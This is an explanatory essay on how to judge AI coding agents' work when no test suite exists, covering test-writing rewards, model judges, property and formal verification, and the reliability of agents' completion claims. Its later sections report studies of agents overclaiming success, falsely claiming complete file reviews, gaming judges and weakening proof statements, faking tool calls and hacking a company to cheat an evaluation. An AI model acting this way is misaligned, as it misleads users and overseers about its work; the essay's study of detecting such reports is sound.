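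Suppose 6 of the 16 programs are correct and 10 are wrong. A generated test that accepts all 6 correct programs gets one point for each wrong program it rejects, so a test that rejects 7 scores +7. A test that accepts all 16 programs scores 0. A test that rejects even one correct program loses a point for each wrong program it accepts, so a test that accepts 4 scores −4. The model's programs earn a separate reward for passing the trusted tests.

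The reward comes from a calculation about picking the program that passes the most generated tests. Let $t$ be the chance that a test is correct, $a$ the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and $b$ the chance that a wrong program passes an incorrect test. On average, each test gives a correct program a lead over a wrong one of

$$d = t(1-a) - (1-t)b.$$

If $d$ is positive, adding more tests makes the right choice more likely. For example, if half the tests are correct, with $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.1$, the lead is 0.25 per test. A shared misreading raises $b$, because the wrong programs pass the wrong tests. If $b$ rises to 0.8, the lead becomes −0.1, and adding more tests makes the wrong choice more likely.

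CURE raised the share of generated tests that were correct by an average of 37.8 percentage points for two Qwen2.5 models. The share of problems the models solved rose by 5.3 points with one attempt, and by 9.0 points when the generated tests were used to pick the best of 16 attempts. CURE lowered $a$ to 36.5% and $b$ to 9.1%, while a simpler reward that only required tests to accept correct programs left them at 42.2% and 14.7%.

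Wang and colleagues then used tests written by a CURE-trained model as the reward for training another model, which improved about as much as it did with the trusted tests. This suggests a way to train on problems that have no tests, although the model that wrote the tests had first learned from 4,500 problems that came with tests.

In *ReVeal*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to use its own tests while it works. Over several rounds, it writes a program and tests, runs the tests, and revises both. Its reward for testing is the share of its tests that a known correct program passes, plus credit if the next version of its own program improves. Without that credit, the model could earn the full testing reward by writing only easy tests. During training, the share of correct tests rose from about 50% to nearly 90%.

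The finished model solved 36.9% of a set of programming puzzles in the first round and 42.4% by the nineteenth, even though it had trained on only three rounds. The conference version, *ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026), reports that the improvement continues for more than 20 rounds.

CURE and ReVeal trained on self-contained puzzles with complete descriptions, which are much closer to the date bug than to the expense app. During training, ReVeal also ran each generated test on a known correct program and gave the model feedback only from tests that passed. No such program exists when the model is working on something new, so the model treats all its tests as correct. If it misread the refund rule in a test but wrote the right code, it could change the code to pass the test, and Ben would owe €40 again.

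## What can judge new software when there is no test suite?

If the agent misread the refund rule before it wrote its tests, Ana and Ben need some other check on the app. They could have another model read the code or use the app, they could complain when something looks wrong, or they could check rules that must hold whatever they enter. *The Verification Horizon* compares verifiers by three properties, which are also useful for choosing between these substitutes:

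- scalability: whether the verifier can cheaply score as many attempts as training needs
- faithfulness: how much of what the user really wants the score reflects
- robustness: whether the score stays reliable on unusual work, including work by a model that has learned to score well

According to the Qwen Team, most verifiers have only two of three properties: low cost, faithfulness to what the user wants, and resistance to gaming. Tests are cheap and fairly hard to game, but they check only a small part of what the user wants. Judge models are cheap and faithful, but a model in training can learn to exploit them. Expert reviewers are faithful and hard to fool, but too slow and expensive for training.

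### A judge with a checklist

The Qwen Team built a judge for web pages that receives the user's request, the page's source code, several screenshots and a checklist. The screenshots show what a visitor sees first, the full length of the page, and the page with its menus and tabs open. For the expense app, the checklist might include "shows the total for the month" and "fits on a phone screen". The judge scores each item from 0 to 10 and gives reasons. The checklists average 25.9 items, more than a third of which concern what the page does. Checklists also helped human judges agree, because without them people tended to prefer pages that looked impressive but didn't work properly.

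The team compared how the judge and people ranked eight models that had each attempted the same 671 web tasks. The rankings were similar. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.905 with Qwen3.6-Max as the judge and 0.810 with Qwen3.7-Plus. Kendall's coefficient, a related measure, implies that Qwen3.6-Max ordered 25 of the 28 pairs of models as people did, and Qwen3.7-Plus ordered 24.

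The two judges did much worse at comparing individual pairs of pages, agreeing with people only 34–41% of the time. Qwen3.6-Max agreed less often than the other judge, although it was better at ranking the models. Random guessing would agree about 50% of the time if every comparison had a winner, so ties probably explain part of the disagreement. People may have called two pages equal when the judge's scores differed slightly.

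A judge can be poor at single comparisons and still rank models well, because many of its errors cancel out. Suppose it prefers the better model's page 40% of the time, prefers the worse model's page 30% of the time, and otherwise calls a tie. Over 671 tasks, the better model would win about 268 comparisons and lose about 201, and the worse model would have only about a 0.1% chance of coming out ahead.

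Ana and Ben have one app, so the figure for single comparisons is the one that matters to them. It also matters in training, where consistent errors do more harm than random ones. When the Qwen Team used judges of this kind as the reward, the model raised its scores by writing longer and longer code for the page's styling and behaviour.

The judge also never presses a button. A screenshot shows the page at one moment, so the judge has to predict from the code what will happen when Ana enters a refund. This kind of code reading failed to catch the `reverse()` bug in the date library.

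### A judge that uses the page

The Qwen Team therefore built a second judge that operates the page in a browser:

1. A program loads the page and lists what a user can operate, such as buttons, text fields and keyboard shortcuts. A model writes a checklist of critical points and details.
2. A model plans all the actions in advance, such as clicking, scrolling and filling in a form.
3. A program called Playwright carries out the plan in a real browser and records the screen, the changes to the page and any error messages.
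4. A judge model scores images from the recording, together with the source code, against the checklist.

For the expense app, the plan might be to log in as Ana, add an €80 chair as a shared expense, then log in as Ben and check the balance. Planning all the steps in advance takes less work than deciding after each click, and it avoids a long chain of decisions in which one mistake leads to others. But the plan can't adapt. If the app unexpectedly requires Ana to confirm her email address, the later steps may all fail and make a working app look broken.

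Reinforcement learning with the browser judge led to higher test scores than with two judges that never operated the page, and code length stayed stable. Extra styling code barely raises a score that depends mostly on what happens in the browser.

The Qwen Team also used the browser judge to choose training examples for an unfinished version of Qwen3.7-Plus. The model made four attempts at each task, and further training taught it to imitate the attempt that the judge rated highest. Its score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. Its rating on QwenWebBench, an automatic benchmark of 300 web tasks, rose from 1509 to 1545. On the scale used for chess ratings, a lead of 36 points means winning about 55% of comparisons:

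$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-36/400}} \approx 0.55.$$

The human result is better evidence than the QwenWebBench result, because a judge of the same kind scores QwenWebBench. Rescoring the same recordings could also move a model's rating by up to 26 points. Both results compare the model with itself before the extra training, so they don't separate the effect of the judge's choices from the effect of having more examples.

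The browser judge can detect that Ben still owes €40 after Ana returns the chair, but it can't determine whether that is wrong. Its checklist comes from a model that was given the same request as the agent, so the checklist may contain the same assumption about refunds as the agent's code.

### A judge that inspects a whole project

For larger projects, the Qwen Team used an agent as the judge. The agent breaks the specification into a checklist, inspects and runs the project, and gives the project an overall score. The team tried this on the 104 tasks of NL2Repo-Bench, which ask for whole Python libraries. For each task, the team collected up to four versions of the library from different models and used the original project's tests to find the best one. The next table shows how often the judge, an earlier Qwen-Plus model, also rated that version highest. The last column shows the gap between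 the best version and the judge's choice, in percentage points of tests passed.

| Instructions | Main change | Best version chosen | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | Run the code as well as reading it | 57.9% | 8.6 |
| v2 | Check that the whole project works from end to end | 63.9% | 8.8 |
| v3 | Don't repair the project or excuse its failures | 62.4% | 8.1 |
| v4 | Read only the parts of the code that matter | 67.4% | 8.9 |
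| v5 | Follow many more detailed rules | 59.6% | 9.8 |

Each change addressed a fault the team had seen in the judge's work. Before v1, the judge often read the code and passed it without running anything. With v1, it tested individual functions and could give a good score to a library that failed on import. With v2, it sometimes fixed a bug before grading the project, ran the project's own tests instead of writing new ones, or argued that a failed test didn't matter. The list of rules in v5 seems to have been too long for the model to follow all at once.

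The rise from 57.9% to 67.4% overstates the improvement. The judge chose the best version more often with v4, but the average shortfall hardly changed, so its wrong choices must have been worse. The percentages also vary by chance. In a separate comparison of judge models, Qwen 3.6 Plus, apparently the same judge model, scored 62.6% with the v4 instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 did best in that comparison, with 70.4% and a shortfall of 5.2 points.

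A good score from this judge is also weak evidence that a project works. Under the instructions, 8 out of 10 is a pass, but projects that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 8 or higher passed only 61.5% of the original tests on average.

The judge still helped somewhat in choosing training examples. A smaller Qwen model scored 11.4 before training, 21.6 after training on 9,139 randomly chosen examples, and 23.5 after training on the same number of examples that the judge had passed. Training for longer on all 19,050 examples, without the judge, gave a score of 24.8.

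All these measurements relied on the original projects' tests. Without them, the team could not have known that v4 was better than v5. For an expense app without tests, nobody knows which instructions work best or how many faults the judge misses.

### Feedback from users

The people who asked for the software know best what they wanted, and they often reveal it in their next message. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 conversations between senior engineers at its company and a coding assistant. A judge model labelled each user reply as positive, neutral or negative towards the assistant's previous work. For example, "The height is still not restricted" is a negative reply. For the expense app, a negative reply might be "I returned the chair, so why does Ben still owe me €40?"

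Of users' replies after their opening requests, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and only 3.5% positive. Satisfied users usually just ask for the next thing. The complaints were more informative. In 56.6% of them, the assistant had understood the request but carried it out incorrectly, and in 21.1% it had misunderstood it.

When the model was trained to imitate the conversations, leaving out the work that users rejected made it worse. Its average score on three versions of SWE-bench was 37.2% without that work and 41.8% when it learned equally from everything. It did best, at 44.4%, when the rejected work counted for slightly less. Work that draws a complaint presumably still contains a lot of good code.

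Another method makes the model more likely to produce work like the parts users approved of and less likely to produce work like the parts they rejected. This gave 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for plain imitation, and the score on an internal benchmark rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. All of these benchmarks concern existing software, so the results don't show that feedback helps an agent build better new apps.

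User feedback reflects only the faults that users notice. An engineer sees at once that a page won't load, but Ana and Ben might use a wrong balance for months without complaining, and the judge would label their replies neutral. Feedback also arrives after delivery. A company with thousands of users can use it to improve its next model, but Ana and Ben would have to find the faults in their app themselves.

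### Rules instead of expected answers

Some checks let a computer run thousands of tests without anyone working out the right answer to each. One of them, property-based testing, starts with a rule that should hold for every input. *Agentic Verification* (Osmani, 2026) recommends this method for coding agents and gives example rules, including that sorting a list never changes its contents. A tool generates hundreds or thousands of inputs and looks for one that breaks the rule.

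Suppose the app splits a shared expense, in cents, like this:

```python
def split(cents):
    half = round(cents / 2)
    return half, half        # Ana's share, Ben's share
```

A property test written with the Python tool Hypothesis can check that the two shares add up to the expense:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.integers(min_value=1, max_value=1_000_000))
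def test_split_adds_up(cents):
    ana, ben = split(cents)
    assert ana + ben == cents
```

An ordinary test with an €80 chair would pass, but this one soon tries an odd number of cents and fails. The tool then looks for the simplest input that still fails, which here is an expense of one cent. The rule doesn't depend on who pays the odd cent, so the couple needn't have decided that. The agent could repair the function like this:

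```python
def split(cents):
    ben = cents // 2         # half, rounded down
    return cents - ben, ben
```

As Osmani points out, a property test also runs the code on inputs that the agent wouldn't have chosen. But somebody still chooses the rule, and this one is so easy to satisfy that a function that charged Ben for every expense in full would pass.

Metamorphic testing can catch that mistake by comparing two related results, as it could for the `day_first` bug. In the expense app, swapping Ana and Ben in every entry should reverse the debt. If Ben owes €40 after Ana pays €80, Ana should owe €40 after Ben pays €80. The function that charges Ben for everything fails this test, because Ben owes €80 when Ana pays but Ana owes nothing when Ben pays.

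The repaired function also fails the test, by one cent. When Ana pays €10.01, Ben owes €5.00, but when Ben pays, Ana owes €5.01, because the function always charges the odd cent to Ana. The couple might call that a bug or might not care, but the test still shows a decision that the agent made without telling them.

Neither test catches the misread refund, because the shares still add up and the mistake affects both partners in the same way. A tester could catch it by comparing the balance before a purchase with the balance after a full refund, but only if they already knew that a refund should cancel the debt.

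Differential testing compares two programs on the same inputs, as with the old and new versions of Bun. Ana and Ben could compare their app with an old spreadsheet, or with a second app that another agent built from the same paragraph. They would enter the same random lists of expenses into both and look only at the cases where the balances differed.

*Keel* (2026) gives a large example. The paper's authors ran Keel, a program that checks safety proofs inside an operating system, alongside an existing checker on about 64 million altered proofs. The comparison exposed five bugs in the existing checker, two of which had not turned up any other way. When the existing checker accepted a step that Keel rejected, either the existing checker had a bug or the step was valid but outside Keel's specification, and the authors had to read each case to find out which. For the expense app, Ana and Ben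 would have to settle the disagreements themselves. If both apps had the same mistake in the refund rule, comparing them would not reveal it.

These three methods take little compute to run, and longer code or a tidy layout doesn't affect their results. But when used as training rewards, they can favour programs that do very little. For example, an app that always reports a balance of zero passes the test that swaps Ana and Ben.

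### What does a formal proof leave open?

A property test tries some of the possible expenses, while a proof covers all of them. For the repaired `split`, the proof takes one line. If $n$ is the expense in cents and $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$ is half of it, rounded down, then

$$(n - \lfloor n/2 \rfloor) + \lfloor n/2 \rfloor = n.$$

People or models write proofs about programs in a formal language, such as Lean or Rocq, and these can run to millions of lines for larger programs. A small program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows, which makes the proof itself very hard to game. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that writing proofs suits language models well because it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

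Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a library large amounts of random data to find crashes. Anthropic turned each fuzz test's expected outcome into a formal statement about the compiled program. Claude then wrote the proofs, and Rocq checked them.

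EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that the tested programs end normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. There are more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ such inputs, so fuzzing could never try them all. The work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

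The guarantee covers only 239 ways of calling the libraries, in programs that do one thing at a time, running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. It also doesn't show that the results are right beyond what the fuzz tests assert, so an image library could pass and still return the wrong picture.

The same approach could prove that the expense app never crashes, because that can be specified without knowing what the couple wants. A statement about balances depends on what they want, so it would have to come from another source. The 123 libraries also had fuzz tests to start from, which the app lacks.

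In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that verifies software, explain that one limit of a proof checker is that it can't establish whether the formal model matches the real program. In a case they cite, Claude had to describe how etcd, a database, keeps its copies in agreement. It essentially reproduced the description in the original research paper on the method. That description passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code.

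A proof checker also can't determine whether a formal statement has the intended meaning. In another example from Tolmach and Klaus, a model had to formalise the deliberately false step that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$ (the correct value is 45). The model declared $x$ to be a natural number. Since no natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, the false claim became provable. Tolmach and Klaus also cite an agent for which Lean accepted 89.5% of formal statements as valid, though only 60.5% had the intended meaning. They warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement.

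One remedy is to have people approve the specification before the agent starts the proof. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) did this for the code of the messaging app Signal. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof without help. The system accepted a proof only if Lean checked it against the approved specification. People then have much less to review, but they still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor behaves.

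Such descriptions can be wrong. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a proof about xv6, a small operating system kernel of 6,657 lines. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the processor model that the proof relied on.

Bugs also remain in the parts of a program that nobody has verified. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* describes a decade of work on cryptographic software in which large verified parts stayed free of bugs, but bugs kept appearing in the code around them. In the expense app, even if the function that computes the balance is proved correct, the page could send it the wrong amount. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) argues that the layers closest to the user are the hardest to specify, because no mathematical formula defines a good user interface. Keles would also have people state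 which properties they have proved instead of using the phrase "formally verified software".

For the expense app, one such property could be that a refund always belongs to whoever receives it. Even if an agent proved that the code follows this rule for every possible list of expenses, Ben would still owe €40 for the chair.

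## How far can an agent's claim that the work is done be trusted?

Suppose the agent finishes the expense app and writes: "The app is ready. I tested logging in, adding expenses and the shared balance, and everything works." Ana and Ben have no test suite to compare this with, so they may decide whether to use the app largely on the strength of the message. They need to know three things:

- Is the app correct?
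- Did the agent check it?
- Is the message true about what the agent checked?

Whether an agent's report is true and whether the app works are separate questions. The agent might truthfully report that its refund test passes while the app still shows that a user owes €40 for a returned chair. Or it might falsely claim to have tried the app on a phone-sized screen, even though the app works on one. Tests and reviewers can help determine whether the app is correct, but someone has to read the record of the agent's commands and their outputs to find out what it checked and whether it reported this truthfully.

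### Reports from real projects

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared agents' reports with the agents' own records. They sampled 435 work reports, each from a different session, from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established. A claim didn't count as unfaithful merely because the agent had run no test.

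They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the reports (37.24%). Of these, 62 had one, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more. The 37% is not a task failure rate, because an unsupported claim can turn out to be true, and a report counts as unfaithful even if its only error is a wrong count of files.

To see what kinds of claims go wrong, Yang and colleagues separately collected 339 claims that the agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Some claims belong to more than one category.

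| Problem | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent announced a database fix that did nothing |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for silence without isolating the cause |
| Evidence from the wrong place | 8.3% | The agent called a new release healthy, but the health check was for the old one |

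In the database case, a user's server kept reporting missing tables. The agent added code to create them and, without showing that the code worked, told the user that the tables would now exist before anything tried to read them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code called a routine that threw away every piece of SQL (database commands) because each piece began with a comment.

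Agents often went wrong by treating a partial check as proof of the whole result. One agent tested a rebuilt plugin with a stand-in for its host program. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung as soon as the user tried it. Another agent reported "Done" after passing 225 tests, but it had pushed the code to the wrong repository, so the pull request it was supposed to update hadn't changed.

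Sorting out a disputed claim took the user an average of 4.3 more turns (median three), and the agent's replies and commands took an average of 12.71 minutes (median 5.57). These times exclude the gaps in which the user read a reply and wrote the next message. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in other sessions, though some of that dissatisfaction was presumably about the broken software and not the false report.

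The 37.24% comes from SWE-chat, which covers developers who work in public repositories and chose to share their logs, and which may be missing abandoned sessions. Incomplete records also left some claims unresolved, so the share of unfaithful reports in the sample could be higher. The 69.3% is further limited to problems that a user noticed and the agent admitted. Users probably notice obvious failures, such as a server that won't start, more often than subtle ones, such as a slightly wrong balance.

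### Checking reports automatically

Yang and colleagues used the patterns they had found to build FaithDetector. It gives GPT-6 Astra an agent's report and the record of the work that preceded it, and has the model check each claim in the report against that record. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

| Measure | Simple question | FaithDetector |
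|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found | 59.71% | 86.98% |
| Alarms that were correct | 78.75% | 90.93% |
| Macro-F1 | 80.42% | 93.06% |

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims, so a detector can't do well just by calling everything faithful. The test covered 2,356 claims, and the scores imply that about 480 of them, or a fifth, were unfaithful. FaithDetector missed roughly 60 of those and wrongly flagged about 40 faithful claims.

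FaithDetector correctly flagged a claim that a list had "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user moves down the page. The code had a "Load more" button instead. In one false alarm, it flagged an agent's report that an installation command had created a certain file, because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. The file had been absent before, the command had succeeded, and the command normally creates that file.

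These scores depend on human labels that may share some of the detector's mistakes. Ana and Ben also can't use a detector of this kind to find out whether the app is right. If the agent writes "my refund test passes" and the record shows that it does, the claim is faithful, even if the test checks for the wrong balance.

### Claiming to have read everything

In a real project, it can be hard to tell whether an agent knew enough to describe its work accurately. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) examines the simpler question of whether an agent read the files it was asked to review. The agent's own record shows whether it did, so reporting this accurately takes no special skill.

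The OverclaimBench benchmark has five review tasks, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. The files for each task fit within every model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Twelve models each attempted every task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three tasks, which left 1,140 runs. The prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped their review and did not pressure them to lie.

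A file counted as read if a single line found only in that file had reached the model. Even so, the agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of the runs. Among these incomplete runs, 52.8% explicitly claimed a complete review, 27.5% didn't mention the gap, and 19.6% admitted it. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading. The misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Here are six of the twelve models:

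| Model | Runs with a file unread | Of those: admitted it | Didn't mention it | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 4% | 40% | 56% |

Grok-4.6 rarely made an explicit false claim, but it usually left the reader to assume that the review was complete.

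Agents that left files unread missed more of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the material. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read at least part of every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, but their users at least knew that the review was incomplete.

In a further 1,200 runs with six models, requiring the agent to delegate part of the review to other agents raised the number of complete reviews. But depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the delegated reviews that were still incomplete were misleading.

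These rates probably shouldn't be applied to ordinary coding. The team used only five tasks and designed them to require thorough reading, partly because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mostly by trying them on Claude Opus, which could bias the results against that model. An agent that skips a file in a long review might still report accurately on a ten-line bug fix.

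### Why might training produce false reports?

An agent trained on hidden tests gets the same reward for a date bug patch that passes, whether its closing message is "I ran the full test suite" or "I didn't run anything". The reward therefore gives the agent no direct reason to report accurately.

The incentive to overclaim can be worse if a judge reads the agent's message. Smyth and colleagues suggest that a grader who can't see what happened may prefer a confident claim of completion to an honest account of what is missing. They didn't test this, but they cite OpenAI's explanation that o3 made false claims about its actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench, so that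 training either didn't carry over to long reviews or wasn't strong enough.

Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so short that models' claims to have finished were true. A model could then learn to end a review with "I reviewed every file" without learning to check whether it had. This explanation suggests longer training tasks as the remedy, while the first suggests a better-informed grader.

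### Honest reports of bad work

Agents can also deliver poor work without saying anything false about it. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents written requirements for new AI agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. For each of the ten tasks, the coding agent started with an empty folder and two example cases. Six hidden cases then tested the finished product on other parts of the requirement.

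The results were poor, averaging 11.2 out of 100 over 50 attempts. Yet when Wang and colleagues compared the final reports with the records, they found only 6 of 42 in which the agent claimed to have completed something and the records contradicted it. In a separate group of tasks, which asked agents to improve an existing system, they found 3 such reports out of 19. The combined rate is about 15%, far below the 37.24% in real projects, but the standard was narrower because it counted only completion claims that the records contradicted.

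Much of the work had errors that may not have appeared in the builder's own records. Eleven attempts scored at least 90 on the example cases but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. An agent that reported "both examples work" would have been correct, even though its product was almost useless.

All nine reports that conflicted with the records claimed the work was complete. No report that admitted partial failure conflicted with them, so an agent's report of failure seems more reliable than its claim of completion.

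### What do OpenAI and Anthropic measure?

Both companies now test for false reports and publish the results in system cards, which describe a model's safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a "Coding Deception" test, which counts misleading final messages about completed actions, access to tools, verification or work still running in the background. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a simpler test, the models needed a search tool that wasn't working, and GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as GPT-6 Astra not to mention that the tool was broken.

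OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the instructions its products normally use to discourage it. The ratios are good evidence of improvement on those tasks, but they don't measure how often a user should expect a false report.

In a test closer to normal use, OpenAI had both models continue 54,218 real Codex tasks from past work inside the company, using simulated tools, while a monitor checked for bad behaviour. It raised low-severity flags on 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These flags cover other problems besides overclaiming success, so neither figure is a rate of false completion claims. The monitor also relied on the model's written reasoning, and according to the same card, Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, which could explain some of the drop in flags.

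Newer models' claims that work is done may not keep getting more reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has a section on "Blocker Deception". Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, relays a news report that, in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen doesn't say which model it was compared with, so this is only a reason for caution.

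According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for the Claude 5 models score "false completion claims" and report that Opus 5 sometimes passes on claims from its helper agents without checking them. Digital Applied (2026), summarising the card for Claude Fable 5, gives a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. On OverclaimBench, however, 40 of Fable 5's 100 runs were misleading, so a model that does well on one test of honesty can evidently do badly on another.

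The same card covers Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic also examined in everyday use. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), another summary, describes a review of 886 internal sessions in which the model sometimes skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. A later Anthropic card describes Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure" than recent Claude models. This refers to cases where whoever deploys the model tells it to lie in its standing instructions (the system prompt). Unprompted false reports are a different problem.

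### How much evidence is the word "done"?

The formula for a passing test also works for a claim. Let $s$ be the chance that an agent makes the claim after correct work, and $f$ the chance that it makes the claim after incorrect work. Suppose half of an agent's work is correct, and it says "done" after 98% of its correct work and 80% of its incorrect work. Then

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{“done”}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.98}{0.5 \times 0.98 + 0.5 \times 0.80} \approx 0.55.$$

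The agent admits failure after 2% of its correct work and 20% of its incorrect work, and otherwise says "done". Because it usually says "done" whether or not the work is correct, the claim raises the chance that the work is correct only from 50% to 55%. An admission of failure would be much more informative, lowering that chance to about 9%.

More specific claims can be better evidence. The next table gives illustrative values of $s$ and $f$, assuming for now that the agent's statements are true.

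| Evidence | $s$ | $f$ | Chance correct, starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Done" | 0.98 | 0.80 | 55% | 23% |
| "I ran it and it worked" | 0.95 | 0.50 | 66% | 32% |
| "My own tests pass" | 0.95 | 0.40 | 70% | 37% |
| Hidden tests pass | 0.95 | 0.20 | 83% | 54% |

Running the app once rules out a crash on the home page. The agent's own tests can rule out more, but they may repeat its misreadings of the task, and a thorough trial run could easily be better evidence than a few weak tests. Someone other than the agent writes hidden tests, and a grader runs them and reports the result, so nobody has to rely on the agent's account.

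False statements weaken the evidence in the middle rows. Suppose that when an agent's own tests don't pass, it claims one time in four that they do. Then $s$ becomes 0.9625 and $f$ becomes 0.55, and the chance that the work is correct falls from 70% to 64%. Ana and Ben could bring it back to 70% by running the tests themselves, which might take a minute.

OverclaimBench gives a rough idea of what a claim is worth with real data. Only 366 of the 1,140 reviews, or 32%, touched every file, and 409 others falsely claimed to be complete. Even if all 366 complete reviews also made the claim, it would have been true at most 47% of the time:

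$$\frac{366}{366 + 409} \approx 0.47.$$

### Do missing tests make false claims more common?

An agent's claim that the work is done is easier to check when the project has tests. In a date library with a test suite, the agent can run the tests before it reports, and a maintainer can catch a false "all tests pass" by running one command. In a new expense app without tests, the agent may have only weaker signs of success, such as a server that starts or a page that loads, and may claim from these that the app works. Many of the disputed claims in the SWE-chat conversations were based on weak signs like these.

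But an existing test suite can also make an agent too confident. The agent that sent its code to the wrong repository had 225 passing tests, and none of them could detect that mistake.

None of these studies compared agents' claims on the same tasks with and without runnable tests, so any effect of missing tests on the honesty of agents' reports is only an inference.

The closest comparison is in AgentSWE, where Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent either no example cases or up to four, along with its scores on them, for two tasks. Going from no cases to two raised the average result from 0 to 34.3 on PDF translation and from 4.2 to 33.5 on making presentation slides. With four cases, the PDF result was no better and the slides result fell to 15.2. There were only three attempts per condition, but having examples to test against clearly seemed to improve the work. Wang and colleagues scored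 only the products, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agent's reports also became more accurate.

### What should a report contain?

Yang and colleagues recommend that a completion claim identify the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it and whatever remains unverified. For the expense app, that might look like this:

> I checked commit 7c1e2f0. I ran `pytest`, and all 24 tests passed; I wrote all of them. In the browser, I added an €80 shared chair as Ana, and Ben's page then showed that he owed €40. I didn't check phone screens or what happens when both users add expenses at once. I assumed that a refund belongs to whoever receives it.

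The command lets somebody repeat the check, and the output shows what the check established. In one SWE-chat case, an agent ran a code checker, kept only the output line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and reported "All clean". The line shows that the checker ran but not whether it found errors, and a later check found a formatting error. A user who saw the line next to the claim could have noticed that the line didn't support it.

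The version number guards against reports like the one that called a release healthy based on a check of older code. A list of what the agent didn't check would have helped the user whose plugin hung, because the agent had never started the plugin inside the real program.

The outputs should come from the harness's log where possible, since an agent could miscopy or invent them. Smyth and colleagues cite a METR investigation of OpenAI agents that had hacked the company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on an evaluation. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

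A company could also train agents to write better reports, but penalising only false claims would encourage them to claim as little as possible. Yang and colleagues suggest testing a scoring method on three reports of the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious. The code should get the same score each time, and only the accurate report should get full marks for honesty. They also warn that an agent trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it. Nobody has yet tested whether reports in this form lead people to make better decisions.

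The line about the assumption is an addition for new projects, where the agent has to settle questions the request left open. Ana and Ben probably wouldn't read 24 tests, but they could read one sentence about refunds and tell the agent it had guessed wrong.
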